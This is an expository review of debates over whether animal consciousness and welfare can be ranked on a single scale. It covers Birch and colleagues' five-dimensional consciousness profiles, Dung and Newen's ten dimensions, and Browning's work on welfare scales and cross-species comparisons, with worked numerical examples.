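# Animal consciousness and welfare: the multidimensional view and the case against a single scale

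## Before 2020: levels of consciousness and sums of welfare

Animal consciousness is the capacity of non-human animals to have subjective experiences of the world and of their own bodies. Animal welfare is how well an animal's life goes for it. Both matter to decisions about farms, laboratories and zoos, where people often have to weigh the interests of one kind of animal against those of another. The philosopher Heather Browning (2019), in *If I Could Talk to the Animals*, estimates that people farm over 70 billion animals a year and catch another one to three trillion fish.

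The simplest way to compare such different animals is to place them all on one scale. By 2020 two were in use. One came from hospital medicine and ran from coma to full wakefulness. The other came from economists, charities and philosophers who wanted to add up suffering across whole farming systems.

Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) defines sentience as the capacity to have valenced experiences, meaning experiences that feel good or bad. Pain, fear and grief have negative valence, while pleasure and comfort have positive valence. Some writers use "sentience" more broadly. Lee (2020), in *Does sentience come in degrees?*, applies it to any organism that is phenomenally conscious, meaning that it has experiences at all. A creature that could see but never felt good or bad would be sentient in Lee's sense but not in Birch's.

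### Levels of consciousness

Clinicians who treat severe brain injuries sort patients by "level of consciousness", from coma at the bottom to alert wakefulness at the top. In between are conditions such as the minimally conscious state, in which a patient shows slight and fluctuating signs of awareness. According to *The entropic brain today*, assessment has tended to rely on responsiveness, meaning how a patient's body and behaviour react to a controlled stimulus.

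In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Jonathan Birch and the comparative psychologists Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton reject extending the scale to other species, though they describe the idea as tempting. The extended scale would place crows and other birds, fish, octopuses and bees on a single line, and one could then ask whether an octopus is more conscious than a bee.

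Growing evidence of consciousness in several of these groups makes the idea more attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* describes crows that learned to remember a coloured square until a second cue told them how to report it. Injured trout, goldfish and zebrafish rub the affected area, and do so less when given an anaesthetic. Octopuses injected with acid came to avoid the chamber where they had felt its effects, even though they had previously preferred it. Each result is evidence that the group tested has experiences, but none measures a quantity that the groups share, because the crow study tested visual memory and the fish and octopus studies tested for pain.

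### The objection from human patients

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued against the assumption that one person can be more conscious than another overall. Páleník (2024) describes their alternative in *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* A person's global state, or overall conscious condition, varies in at least two ways. One is the range of contents that reach experience, since a sedated person may perceive only fragments. The other is what the person can do with those contents, such as reason about them, report them or act on them. A patient may do well on one and badly on the other, and a single level can't represent that difference.

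Psychedelic drugs are a clear example from outside the clinic. In Páleník's account, they seem to enrich perception and imagination but tend to weaken attention and volition. There is no good answer to whether they raise or lower a person's level of consciousness, because they appear to do both.

The objection is useful in assessing patients. In Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness*, Hohwy suggests asking what a patient is conscious of, such as whether they hear their family's voices or only unintelligible noise. Finding out may require brain imaging and other tests of particular abilities. Later findings fit this advice. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* cites evidence that levels such as coma, sleep and wakefulness do not correspond to a single neural mechanism, and that each patient shows unique characteristics.

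One-dimensional measures have survived, in some cases because they are applied more narrowly. The entropic brain hypothesis relates the entropy of spontaneous brain activity, roughly its unpredictability, to how broad or expansive an experience feels. Its proponents accept that consciousness has other dimensions but choose to study this one. Bayne and colleagues could accept this approach, since a scale for one aspect of consciousness does not rank consciousness as a whole.

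Integrated information theory is a rival to their view. It equates the quantity of consciousness with a single number, Φ (phi), which measures how far a system's causal structure resists division into independent parts. If the theory is true, a single scale exists whether or not anyone can measure it. Researchers can currently compute Φ only for very simple models, not for any animal, and they use rough substitutes for it when they study real brains. The theory also implies that a plain grid of logic gates could have an arbitrarily high Φ, a counterintuitive prediction that one of its developers accepts.

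Birch and colleagues extend the objection to animals, arguing that if the states of human patients vary along several dimensions, the ordinary waking states of different species should vary along at least as many. They propose replacing the single scale with five dimensions.

### Complete and partial rankings

Some states may still be ranked against each other even if others cannot. A ranking is complete if every pair of items is either ordered or tied, and partial if some pairs are neither. For example, if one person has higher cholesterol and another has higher blood pressure, there may be no answer to which of them is healthier, but both may be clearly healthier than someone who does worse on every measure.

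Suppose consciousness had two dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5. State A scores 3 and 5, state B scores 2 and 4, and state C scores 5 and 1. A is higher than B on both dimensions, so it ranks above B whatever the weights. But A is lower than C on the first dimension and higher on the second, so ranking them requires choosing weights. With equal weights, A leads by 8 to 6, but if the first dimension counts three times as much as the second, C leads by 16 to 14.

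Páleník puts the point in terms of aggregation functions, which are rules for combining several dimensions into one order. A single admissible rule gives a complete ranking, but if several are admissible, two states are ranked only when all the rules agree on their order. If consciousness has a very large number of dimensions, almost no state will rank at least as high as another on every one, so the partial ranking will order very few pairs.

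So the objection of Bayne and colleagues counts against a complete ranking of conscious states. A barely responsive patient can still rank below an alert one if the first is lower on every dimension.

The philosopher Andrew Lee has moved towards defending degrees of consciousness. In 2020 he advised against talk of degrees until someone had explained what it meant. He also distinguished degrees from continuity and vagueness, which people confuse with them. A dimmer switch with ten fixed settings gives degrees of light without a continuous range, and the concept "scientist" has blurred edges even though nobody is "more scientist" than a colleague. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), Lee then argued that the main objections to degrees fail and that most theories of consciousness imply them. In *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* (2026), Lee and Mankowitz add an argument from language. They argue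 that "conscious" can work as an adjective with a minimal standard, like "bent". A rod with any bend in it is bent, but one rod can still be more bent than another. This answers the charge that the question "which is more conscious?" is meaningless, but it does not supply weights for comparing a human with an octopus.

### The welfare sum

The other scale concerns subjective welfare, which is how well an animal's life goes for it, taken as the sum of its valenced (pleasant or unpleasant) experiences. Scientists cannot observe those experiences directly, so they rely on measurable indicators such as heart rate or vocalisation. An animal's capacity for welfare, or welfare range, is the span between the worst and the best experiences it can have. According to Faria's (2024) review of Tatjana Višak's *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, the prevailing philosophical view is that species with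 greater cognitive or emotional abilities have a greater capacity for welfare.

Moral weight, a separate idea, is how much an individual's interests count in an ethical decision compared with another's. Many utilitarians derive it almost entirely from capacity for welfare, but someone might give extra weight to an animal in their own care without thinking it feels more than other animals do.

To compare the suffering that different practices cause, analysts use a simple product:

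total suffering = number of animals × duration × intensity

Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, imagines a zoo manager who can afford either new logs for a tank of ten lungfish or a heated rock for the lion's enclosure. The logs would benefit ten animals and the rock only one, so the choice depends on how much each animal would gain. Charities face the same problem when they divide a budget between campaigns for hens and campaigns for fish, and some estimate the years of suffering that each donated dollar prevents.

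Governments have a further reason to want a unit of animal welfare. Many of them judge regulations by benefit-cost analysis, which expresses every effect in money as far as possible. The United States has required it for major federal rules since 1981. In *Beyond ordinal scales*, the philosopher Bob Fischer (2025) explains why asking the public to put a price on animal welfare works badly. In a well-known survey, people offered very similar amounts to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds. Health economists avoid this insensitivity to numbers by valuing one unit of human health and multiplying. If preventing the loss of one healthy year of life is worth $100,000, preventing the loss of 1,000 is worth $100 million. A unit of animal welfare would allow the same calculation for chickens.

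Browning, in *Assessing Measures of Animal Welfare*, reproduces a calculator that the writer Brian Tomasik built on these lines. These are five of its rows:

| Product | Days of life | Days added for pain of death | Suffering per day (beef cattle = 1) | Sentience multiplier | Kg per animal | Weighted days of suffering per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 1,825 | 15 | 2 | 0.95 | 30,000 | 0.12 |
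| Chicken | 42 | 10 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 66 |
| Cage eggs | 501 | 7.5 | 4 | 0.9 | 16 | 110 |
| Farmed salmon | 639 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 250 |
| Farmed catfish | 820 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 1,600 |

For chicken, the 42 days of life plus the 10 days for death make 52. Multiplying by 3 for intensity and 0.8 for sentience gives about 125, and dividing by 1.9 kilograms gives 66. The last step accounts for the number of animals, since a kilogram of meat takes about half a chicken or two and a half catfish.

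The results in this table depend heavily on body size, but also on the sentience multiplier, which is a guess about how much a species can suffer. Some of the calculator's conclusions are much more sensitive to that guess than others. Lowering the multiplier for salmon from 0.5 to 0.2 puts a kilogram of salmon below a kilogram of cage eggs, whereas the multiplier for catfish would have to fall to about 0.02 before catfish came level with chicken.

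The scores for quality of life are no more reliable. Browning compares several published sets, and in some of them a positive number means a life with more good than bad. For broilers, the chickens farmers raise for meat, one set gives +3 and others give −6, −8 and −13. The analysts used different scales, so the sizes of the scores are hard to compare, but the sign determines whether an extra broiler adds to the world's welfare, as on the first estimate, or subtracts from it, as on the others.

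### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether such sums make sense depends on what kind of number a welfare score is. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of measurement scales in *Science* in 1946, according to Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales*. Apart from labelling, it has three types. The everyday examples below come from the summary of his work in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*.

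- An ordinal scale gives order only. Geologists rank minerals by hardness according to which one scratches which, and the ranks do not reveal how much harder one mineral is than the next.
- An interval scale also gives meaningful differences. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention.
- A ratio scale has a true zero and so gives meaningful multiples. A stick of two metres is twice as long as a stick of one.

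Standard welfare assessments are mostly ordinal. The widely used Five Domains Model, for example, grades threats to an animal's welfare from A (none) to E (very severe) but does not specify how much worse an E is than a D. A farm can use these grades to decide when to step in, but nobody can multiply a grade of D by 10,000 hens to calculate a sum of welfare.

An interval scale is also not enough when the options involve different numbers of animals. If ten animals are each at welfare level 1 and a single animal is at level 15, the totals are 10 and 15, so the single animal has more welfare. But an interval scale permits moving the zero down by one point, which puts the same animals at 2 and 16. The totals become 20 and 16, and the ten animals now have more welfare. Only a true zero, the point where a life contains as much good as bad, prevents this reversal.

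Economists have begun to build ratio scales out of ordinal grades. Fischer describes an index by Romain Espinosa that starts from the Five Freedoms, a checklist of conditions such as freedom from hunger and from pain. It scores the violation of each freedom from 0 (none) to 4 (very severe), adds the five scores, divides by 15 and subtracts the result from 1. Severe violations of all five give zero, and very severe ones give minus one third, which represents a life worse than death. The index assumes that every freedom matters equally and that each step between grades is the same size, but the original grades support neither assumption. Browning argues in *The measurability of subjective animal welfare* (2022) that welfare itself has the right structure for a ratio scale. But even with a sound scale for lions and another for lungfish, we would not know how many lungfish units equal one lion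 unit.

Some critics object to using a common currency, a single unit in which different goods and harms can be expressed and traded off, because it implies that some quantity of mild, lasting stress equals a brief agony. Fischer accepts that this blurs real differences. He replies that governments will keep using benefit-cost analysis anyway, so welfare scientists should help get the numbers right.

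The disputes about consciousness and welfare are separate, and a view on one does not settle the other. It might be impossible to rank two species by overall consciousness even though they differ measurably in how intensely they feel pain. Even if someone found a reliable way to convert welfare scores between them, that would not settle who should decide how much each species counts in law. There are therefore three questions: whether species can be ranked by consciousness, whether welfare scores can be converted from one species to another, and whether public policy should weigh the interests of all animals on a single scale.

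## 2020: five dimensions of consciousness instead of one ranking

Birch and colleagues extend the objection from human patients to animals, denying that anyone can rank species by how conscious they are. They write that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense".

"Dimensions of Animal Consciousness" proposes a consciousness profile for each species instead of a ranking. A profile gives the species' position on five dimensions (perceptual richness, evaluative richness, unity, temporality and selfhood) and has no overall score. According to the paper, there is an emerging consensus that mammals, birds and at least some cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, have some form of consciousness. Profiles are meant to describe what form it takes.

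### Perception and feeling

Perceptual richness is the level of detail with which an animal consciously perceives its surroundings. It is specific to each sense. An elephant probably has much richer experiences of smell than a human but less detailed visual ones, so the two can't be compared on an overall level of perceptual richness.

Perceptual richness has several components even within one sense. For vision, these are bandwidth (how much the animal sees at any moment), acuity (how small a difference it can notice) and categorisation power (how well it sorts what it sees into high-level categories). A species that does better on all three has richer vision overall. If species often do well on one component and badly on another, researchers may have to compare the components separately.

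Measuring any of this requires a way to tell conscious from unconscious perception. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can still use information about objects there to guide their actions. An animal that reacts to a stimulus might likewise have no experience of it.

Trace conditioning is one possible test. A tone sounds, and a second later a puff of air hits the eye. Evidence suggests that humans learn the connection only if they consciously experience the tone, the puff and the gap between them. An animal that learns it may therefore be conscious of them too, though Birch and colleagues don't regard this as conclusive. But Dung and Newen (2023), in *Profiles of animal consciousness*, later concluded that an animal can probably link two stimuli across a gap without consciously experiencing either, and that only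 learning the exact length of the gap seems to require consciousness.

Evaluative richness concerns valence. Some animals may constantly register small changes in how good or bad things are for them, while others respond only to large ones. Animals may also differ in how many good and bad things they can take into account at once.

In one experiment, rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber. They put up with lower temperatures when the solution was sweeter, which suggests that they weighed sweetness and cold against each other in a common currency. This currency applies within a single animal, so it doesn't let us compare a rat's discomfort with a hen's. The experiment also doesn't show that the rats felt the trade-off, because combining information from different senses, though often associated with consciousness, may not strictly require it. Iguanas and hermit crabs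 make similar trade-offs, but as of 2020 nobody had compared how sophisticated such evaluations are in different species.

### Unity, time and self

Unity is the degree to which an animal's experiences at one moment belong to a single perspective. In humans, unity comes into question when surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Some of these patients name what appears on the right of their visual field, while their left hand draws what appears on the left. Birds have no similar structure, so Birch and colleagues ask whether a bird might be two conscious subjects that cooperate closely.

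Researchers can investigate this by training a bird on a task using one eye and then testing it with the other. Pigeons can transfer what they have learned between the parts of the two visual fields that guide pecking. Nearly all pigeons seem to transfer nothing between the upper and side parts, though a few do, for unknown reasons. The experiment shows which information crosses the brain, but not how many subjects there are, because a single subject might still lack access to some of its own information.

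Temporality is the integration of experience across time. Over less than a second, this integration makes experience a continuous stream rather than a series of disconnected moments. Over longer periods, it includes reliving the past and imagining the future.

The best-known evidence for the longer kind comes from California scrub-jays, which store food. In one experiment, jays learned that one room never contained breakfast and another always did. When they could later store food, they put it in the room without breakfast. Critics had already disputed such findings by 2020, and a bird might prepare for tomorrow without consciously imagining it. Birch and colleagues suggest a more demanding test. Humans take about as long to imagine walking across a room as to walk across it, so evidence that an animal's mental rehearsal lasts as long as the action would point to something very similar in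 that animal.

Selfhood is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. An animal with the simplest form distinguishes events inside its body from events outside it. A more sophisticated form is awareness of one's body as an object that persists over time, and the most sophisticated is awareness of oneself as the subject of a stream of experiences.

The mirror-mark test checks for awareness of the body. In 2019 researchers reported that cleaner wrasse, a fish, could pass it. Wrasse that could see a coloured mark on their throat in a mirror scraped their throats much more often than those with transparent marks or no mirror, as if to remove a parasite. The result was controversial in 2020. Dung and Newen later accepted it as a sign of basic self-awareness, but added that such awareness may feel different to a fish than to an ape. Some primates seem to fail the test, so these results do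 not fit a ranking that puts every primate above every fish. But passing the test would not show that a wrasse is aware of itself as a subject of experience.

### The profiles

Birch and colleagues sketch profiles for elephants, corvids (the crow family) and cephalopods, with separate entries for vision and touch. They call the profiles conjectures because they do not yet have numerical measures of all five dimensions.

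For now, they make only broad comparisons. Mammals such as elephants have a corpus callosum and birds do not, so experience may be more unified in mammals than in birds. It may be less unified still in cephalopods. Asian elephants have also reportedly passed the mirror-mark test. For the other two groups, Birch and colleagues summarise findings on every dimension, including these:

| Dimension | Corvids | Cephalopods |
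|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | Colour and ultraviolet vision; very sensitive to motion | Colour-blind but sensitive to polarised light; may taste with their suckers |
| Evaluative richness | Slide down snowy slopes on a plastic lid, apparently in play; ravens become more pessimistic after exposure to another raven in a negative state | Octopuses play with bottles by squirting water at them; octopuses and squid have nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli |
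| Unity | Each half of the brain dominates in some tasks | Octopus arms work partly independently of the brain; cuttlefish combine both eyes to judge depth |
| Temporality | Scrub-jays remember what food they stored, where and when | Cuttlefish eat less crab now if they expect shrimp later |
| Selfhood | Magpies have reportedly passed the mirror-mark test | No compelling evidence of self-recognition |

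Most of these findings come from different tests, so they are not yet enough to rank the two groups even on one dimension. For example, sliding on a lid and squirting a bottle are both signs of play, but they don't show which animal has the richer feelings.

### Changing the weights

Suppose that researchers overcame these problems and could score every dimension from 0 to 10, using vision alone for perceptual richness. Three invented species might score as follows:

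| Species | Perceptual richness | Evaluative richness | Unity | Temporality | Selfhood | Total with equal weights | Total with the two richness scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 25 | 41 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 28 | 37 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 40 | 58 |

With equal weights, B ranks above A by 28 to 25. If perceptual and evaluative richness each count double, A ranks above B by 41 to 37. The animals have not changed. If the weights are w₁ to w₅, in the order of the columns, A ranks above B exactly when

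4w₁ + 3w₂ > 5w₃ + 2w₄ + 3w₅

The scores do not determine whether this condition holds. A weighted total includes all five dimensions, so Birch and colleagues' objection that a single scale would neglect important ones does not apply to it. The more serious problem is that there is no reason to prefer one set of weights over another.

Species C ranks first with any positive weights, because it scores higher than A and B on every dimension. This comparison needs no numerical scores, only the order of the species on each dimension. Birch and colleagues use the same reasoning when they allow that a species with better bandwidth, acuity and categorisation has richer vision overall. If this reasoning is sound for vision, it should be sound for consciousness as a whole, so their argument is compatible with a partial ranking of species.

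In practice, few pairs of species may be as clear-cut as C and A. Each sense has its own level of perceptual richness, so a species with richer experience in even one sense cannot be ranked below another overall. If octopuses have richer experiences through touch than humans do, humans do not rank above them on every measure, however far ahead humans are on the others.

### Three challenges

Birch and colleagues identify three challenges for their own approach. One is choosing the right grain, meaning how finely to divide consciousness. They accept that no list could capture every interesting difference, and offer their five dimensions as broad headings that researchers can subdivide. But the choice of grain can affect whether one animal ranks above another overall. If A turned out to have better hearing than C, C would no longer rank above A on every dimension of a list that included hearing.

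The dimensions must also be distinct, though they may be correlated. Temporality and selfhood may well increase together, for example, but an animal could conceivably have a continuous stream of experience without being aware of itself as the subject of that experience.

The case against a single scale depends partly on how closely the five dimensions are correlated. If they always rose and fell together, every set of weights would produce the same order, and a single ranking would lose little information. Dung and Newen see no reason to expect this, because species have evolved so differently. The differences between animals' senses support their view, but the correlations between most of the dimensions remain unknown.

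The last challenge is comparing species. Birch and colleagues hope for a standard set of tests that would rank species on each dimension, but acknowledge that none exists. Such tests would have to suit each animal's senses and way of life, or a low score might reflect a badly designed test.

### Does Lee rescue overall comparisons?

Lee argues that most theories of consciousness imply that it comes in degrees. If that is right, the question about the human and the octopus may make sense after all, though Lee accepts that whether consciousness does come in degrees depends on which theory is true.

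But degrees alone don't determine how much weight each dimension should get, so A and B in the invented example still can't be ranked. Ranking them would require a theory that reduces consciousness to one quantity, as integrated information theory does with Φ, and good evidence for that theory.

In *The Light & the Room*, Lee distinguishes two senses of "consciousness": what makes an entity feel some way at all, and what it feels like to be that entity. Profiles describe what it feels like to be a crow or an octopus. Someone could accept them completely and still think that whatever makes a creature feel anything comes in amounts, though none of the tests for the five dimensions measures such an amount.

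### Five dimensions or ten?

Dung and Newen also reject a single hierarchy, but they use ten dimensions:

- **Experience of the world:** perceptual richness, evaluative richness, evaluative intensity (how strongly something feels good or bad) and the unity of the world as the animal experiences it.
- **Experience of oneself:** the unity of the self, agency (the feeling of controlling one's actions) and ownership (the feeling that one's body is one's own).
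- **Ways of processing information:** reasoning, learning and abstraction.

They revise the list partly because they think Birch and colleagues mix evidence that an animal is conscious with evidence of what its consciousness is like. Trace conditioning may suggest that an animal is conscious but reveals little about what its experience is like. Learning to tell similar stimuli apart is not credible evidence of consciousness, but it can indicate rich perception in an animal that we already take to be conscious.

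Dung and Newen start from human consciousness and include a feature only if it is important, could conceivably vary independently of the others and does not reduce to them. Researchers can therefore give reasons for choosing one list over the other, by arguing about whether each dimension meets these conditions. The three processing dimensions are the most doubtful, because Dung and Newen accept that an animal need not experience these processes. They include these dimensions because complex reasoning, learning and abstraction typically depend on consciousness, but that makes these abilities more useful as evidence that an animal is conscious than as descriptions of its consciousness.

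The choice of dimensions depends on purpose and current knowledge. Dung and Newen would add or remove dimensions when comparing only two species, and they accept that starting from humans leaves some human bias in the list. In an announcement by Ruhr-University Bochum (2023), Newen calls comparing behaviour in ten dimensions the best approach available "for the time being".

Adding dimensions makes an overall score harder to defend, because each one needs a weight. It can also undo a ranking. If C ranks above A on every existing dimension but A's feelings are more intense, adding intensity means that C no longer ranks above A on all of them.

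### From consciousness to welfare

Birch and colleagues do not argue that a species with a richer profile has more at stake in how its life goes. In *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, Dung (2023) assumes as a working hypothesis that the welfare of most animals consists entirely of conscious experience, possibly including experiences that feel neither good nor bad. The task is then to work out how each dimension affects an animal's capacity for welfare.

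Perceptual richness seems to matter little in itself. Dung imagines conscious beings that only perceive their surroundings and never move or feel good or bad. Dung is unsure whether their lives could go well or badly, but thinks relieving an animal's pain or fear should almost always take priority over improving these beings' conditions.

Intensity probably matters most for welfare, and the 2020 list does not explicitly include it. A cluster headache is far worse than a mild pinch, however simple the experience. Numbing sadness can also greatly harm a life without being complex.

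Low unity might even increase an animal's capacity for welfare. If an octopus had several separate streams of consciousness, each could suffer, and the animal's total welfare would be the sum of theirs. This would apply only in extreme cases, and nobody knows whether octopuses are one.

Under temporality, Dung considers the speed of experience. An animal with more subjective moments per second would experience a minute of pain as longer. One clue is the rate at which a flickering light starts to look continuous, which averages about 60 flashes per second for humans, 87 for chickens and 145 for tsetse flies. But this rate measures vision, so it is only an uncertain guide to the speed of experience. The ability to imagine the past and future could increase or reduce suffering, since an animal might relive a terrifying event or take comfort in knowing that a pain will soon end. For selfhood,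 Dung finds no compelling argument that a more developed sense of self makes suffering worse.

Species C could therefore have a smaller capacity for welfare than A, despite scoring higher on all five dimensions, if A's feelings were much more intense. Dung concludes that there is a real chance that some animals have a capacity for welfare similar to or greater than that of humans. The problem of how to weight the dimensions also remains, and Dung leaves open whether they contribute to a single welfare score or to different kinds of welfare that cannot be combined.

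Even with agreed weights, researchers would need to compare intensity across species, and Dung and Newen know of no method for doing so in detail. Dung explains that comparing choices is not enough, because an animal's choices depend on how strong its preferences are relative to each other. If one species felt both the pleasure of sugar and the discomfort of cold three times as strongly as another, the two would make the same trade-offs in the rats' experiment.

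## 2019 to 2023: Browning on measuring and comparing welfare

Welfare might have only one dimension even if consciousness has five or ten. If an animal's welfare depends solely on how good or bad its experiences feel, then perceptual richness, unity and selfhood matter to welfare only to the extent that they affect those feelings. If a rat uses its feelings to weigh sweetness against cold, those feelings may lie on a single scale for that rat. Browning defends such a scale for each animal, then asks whether anyone can convert one animal's scale into another's.

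### A common currency within one animal

Hunger, fear, boredom, comfort and curiosity have different causes, feel different and lead to different behaviour. In her 2019 thesis, Browning separates the question of whether they all contribute to a single underlying state of welfare from the question of whether scientists can work out how much each contributes.

Browning gives several reasons for thinking that the underlying state exists. People talk easily about an animal's overall quality of life, and when she considers her own mild hunger, comfortable chair and lingering cold, she finds she feels good on balance. She admits that this is weak evidence, since people talk just as easily about overall health, which may be only a convenient summary of separate facts.

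Her better argument is that animals choose flexibly between competing needs, so they seem to require a common measure of how much each need matters. A lizard that is hungry, thirsty and cold, for example, must choose whether to eat, drink or find shelter first. Several scientists have proposed that the common measure is pleasure, and there is some evidence that different pleasures, such as those of food and sex, rely on similar brain systems.

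But an animal's brain might compare the urgency of thirst and cold on a common scale, and so choose which to relieve, without merging them into one experience. Good and bad feelings might also not combine into a single state. The welfare scientist David Mellor scores positive and negative welfare separately, though Browning points out that he also writes of the overall balance between the two. If there is no single underlying state to measure, she would still let people construct weights for practical purposes, but with less confidence in the scores.

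### From order to ratios

In *The measurability of subjective animal welfare*, Browning argues that different uses of welfare scores need ordinal, interval and ratio scales, and that welfare has the right properties for all three. Her thesis sets out the steps:

1. Feelings affect an animal's body and behaviour, so they are detectable in principle.
2. Some welfare states are better than others, which is enough for an ordinal scale. A bear rolling in a pool with its companions is better off than a malnourished lion pacing on concrete.
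3. People can make sense of trading one change in welfare against another, so the differences between states must be meaningful. This gives an interval scale.
4. Welfare has a natural zero, where an animal feels nothing good or bad or where the two balance. This gives a ratio scale.

Step 2 faces an objection from close cases, such as comparing how good a lion feels while hunting with how good a bear feels while catching fish. The philosopher James Griffin thought that some comparisons of wellbeing have no exact answer. Browning replies that Griffin took wellbeing to depend on informed desires. She argues that if it depends on experience instead, there can be a fact about which animal feels better even when nobody can measure finely enough to discover it.

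Step 3 is the weakest. Suppose three states have welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3, and someone replaces these numbers with 1, 4 and 9. The order and every exchange that an animal would accept or refuse stay the same, but the gap between the second and third states is now larger than the gap between the first two. Economists can derive rates of substitution from order alone, so the existence of trade-offs does not establish that differences in welfare have sizes. Browning also relies on the intuition that feelings vary smoothly in intensity. That is plausible, since a burn seems much worse than a pinch, but it depends on introspection, which she regards as unreliable.

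Step 4 is easier to accept, though Browning leaves open how anyone would locate the zero in practice.

Another difficulty is that indicators need not rise in proportion to feelings. An animal that flees when a person is eight metres away is probably about as frightened as one that flees at six. An animal that flees at two metres is probably much more frightened than one that allows a person to touch it, although the gap is again two metres. Because nobody can check an indicator against the feeling itself, Browning (2023), in *Validating indicators of subjective animal welfare*, proposes a method based on robustness, meaning agreement between tests that depend on different assumptions.

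### Stronger feelings or stronger responses

Even if scientists overcame these problems and had a sound scale for each animal, comparing the animals would require a formula for converting between the scales, like the one for inches and centimetres. According to Browning's 2023 paper on comparisons, no such formula is available for welfare, because the data fit more than one answer. An animal that responds more strongly than another may feel more, or it may just be more expressive. This problem would remain even if everyone agreed that both animals were sentient.

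Browning gives the example of two otters she used to work with, Paddy and Sneezy. She imagines a test in which each otter receives some yabbies (Australian crayfish) and researchers combine measures such as vocalisation and heart rate into one score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. Across a wide range of conditions, Paddy's scores run from 15 in the worst to 350 in the best, and Sneezy's from 2 to 180.

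Researchers could assume equal capacity, meaning that both otters have the same worst and best levels of welfare. They would then work out how far up its own range each otter is:

position = (score − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The ratio is 185 ÷ 335 for Paddy and 98 ÷ 178 for Sneezy. Both come to about 0.55, so the otters enjoy the yabbies equally and Paddy is just more expressive. The calculation assumes that responses rise linearly with welfare, a simplification Browning acknowledges.

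Alternatively, researchers could assume equal response, meaning that the same score reflects the same welfare in both otters. Browning concludes from this that Paddy enjoys the yabbies twice as much as Sneezy does. That conclusion also requires a score of zero to mark neutral welfare. But Paddy scores 15 even in her most unpleasant condition, so the neutral point is probably higher. If it were 50, Paddy would be 150 points above it and Sneezy 50, so Paddy would enjoy the yabbies three times as much.

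Browning sets aside the possibility that one otter expresses pleasure the way the other expresses distress, because an animal that approached what it hated and avoided what it loved would be unlikely to survive. But evolution gives much less reason to expect that two animals with equally strong feelings will respond equally strongly.

### What would justify each assumption

The best case for comparing welfare is when two animals respond similarly across many conditions. Researchers can then assume equal capacity and equal response, because otherwise differences in feeling and in expressiveness would have to cancel out by chance. Browning expects such cases to be rare.

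Equal capacity is more plausible when two animals have similar brains. The structures that generate feelings appear to have a common origin at least across mammals. A shared evolutionary history also supports the assumption, since animals that faced the same pressures may have evolved feelings of similar strength. How far this reasoning extends depends on the function of feelings. Under some theories, it might apply only within a species. Browning finds that the few welfare scientists who write about comparing species usually assume equal capacity without defending it.

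Treating equal responses as signs of equal welfare requires evidence that the indicator means the same thing in the animals being compared. Mice urinate in a new environment to mark it with scent, whereas rats do so out of fear. Tethering lowers levels of corticosteroids, a group of stress hormones, in bulls but raises them in pigs. Prey animals often stay silent when in pain, because a cry would alert predators. Heart rate may be a better basis for comparison than behaviour, because the bodily mechanisms that control it seem to vary less between individuals.

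Agreement between indicators can also support equal response. If Paddy reacts more strongly than Sneezy on every measure, stronger feelings would explain the pattern. But if one part of the brain drives all the measures, they are not independent, and a single difference in expressiveness would explain the pattern just as well. Browning notes that researchers can investigate this by tracing the pathways that produce each response.

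Browning suggests in her thesis that brain imaging might eventually bypass the problem. In humans, the intensity of some brain activity correlates with the intensity of pain people report. Applying this to other animals would still mean assuming that the same activity produces the same intensity of feeling in different brains.

### One lion or ten lungfish

These kinds of evidence are strongest within a species and weakest between distantly related species like those in Browning's zoo, where a manager must choose between logs for ten lungfish and a heated rock for one lion. Scientists would probably have to use different indicators for each species.

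Suppose each animal would gain the same share, s, of its own welfare range. If L is the lion's range and F is a lungfish's, the lion gains s × L and the lungfish gain 10 × s × F between them. The logs do more good exactly when

F > L ÷ 10

so a lungfish's range must exceed a tenth of the lion's. In her thesis, Browning imagines unequal gains, of 20% for each lungfish and 30% for the lion. The lungfish's range would then have to exceed 15% of the lion's. Nobody knows whether it exceeds either figure.

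When the numbers of animals differ greatly, a rough idea of their ranges might be enough. If the tank held 10,000 lungfish and every animal gained the same share of its range, the logs would do more good unless a lungfish's range were less than a ten-thousandth of the lion's.

Browning thinks one comparison is possible without conversion, because neutral welfare is the same for every animal. If the lungfish are stressed by the lack of cover and the lion is already content, the lion is better off. But this doesn't show how much each animal would gain, so the manager still could not tell which purchase would do more good.

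Changing the definition of welfare does not help much either. If welfare means satisfying preferences, the manager needs to know whether a lion wants its favourite thing as strongly as a lungfish wants its own. If it means health, the manager has to decide whether a kidney infection in a lion is worse than an injured fin in a lungfish, with no agreed way to weight different aspects of health.

### Deciding without a comparison

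When neither assumption is justified, Browning considers two other ways to decide. One is to set moral weights by convention, for instance by treating a full range of welfare as equally important for every animal. If each of the ten lungfish gained 20% of its range and the lion gained 30%, the totals would be 2 for the lungfish and 0.3 for the lion, so the manager would buy the logs.

However, this choice might produce much less welfare. If the lungfish's welfare range were a twentieth of the lion's, the logs would add only a third as much welfare as the heated rock. A utilitarian, who wants equal experiences to count equally, would consider that the wrong result. Other conventions could give different answers, and Browning warns that any of them may be arbitrary.

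The manager could also change the decision rule. Under the Pareto rule, a change is acceptable if it benefits someone and harms nobody. This requires no comparison between species, but both purchases meet the standard, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. It also can't settle choices in which one animal must lose for another to gain. Rules that give priority to the worst off can settle those choices, but the manager must first find out which animal is worse off, and that often requires the missing comparison between species.

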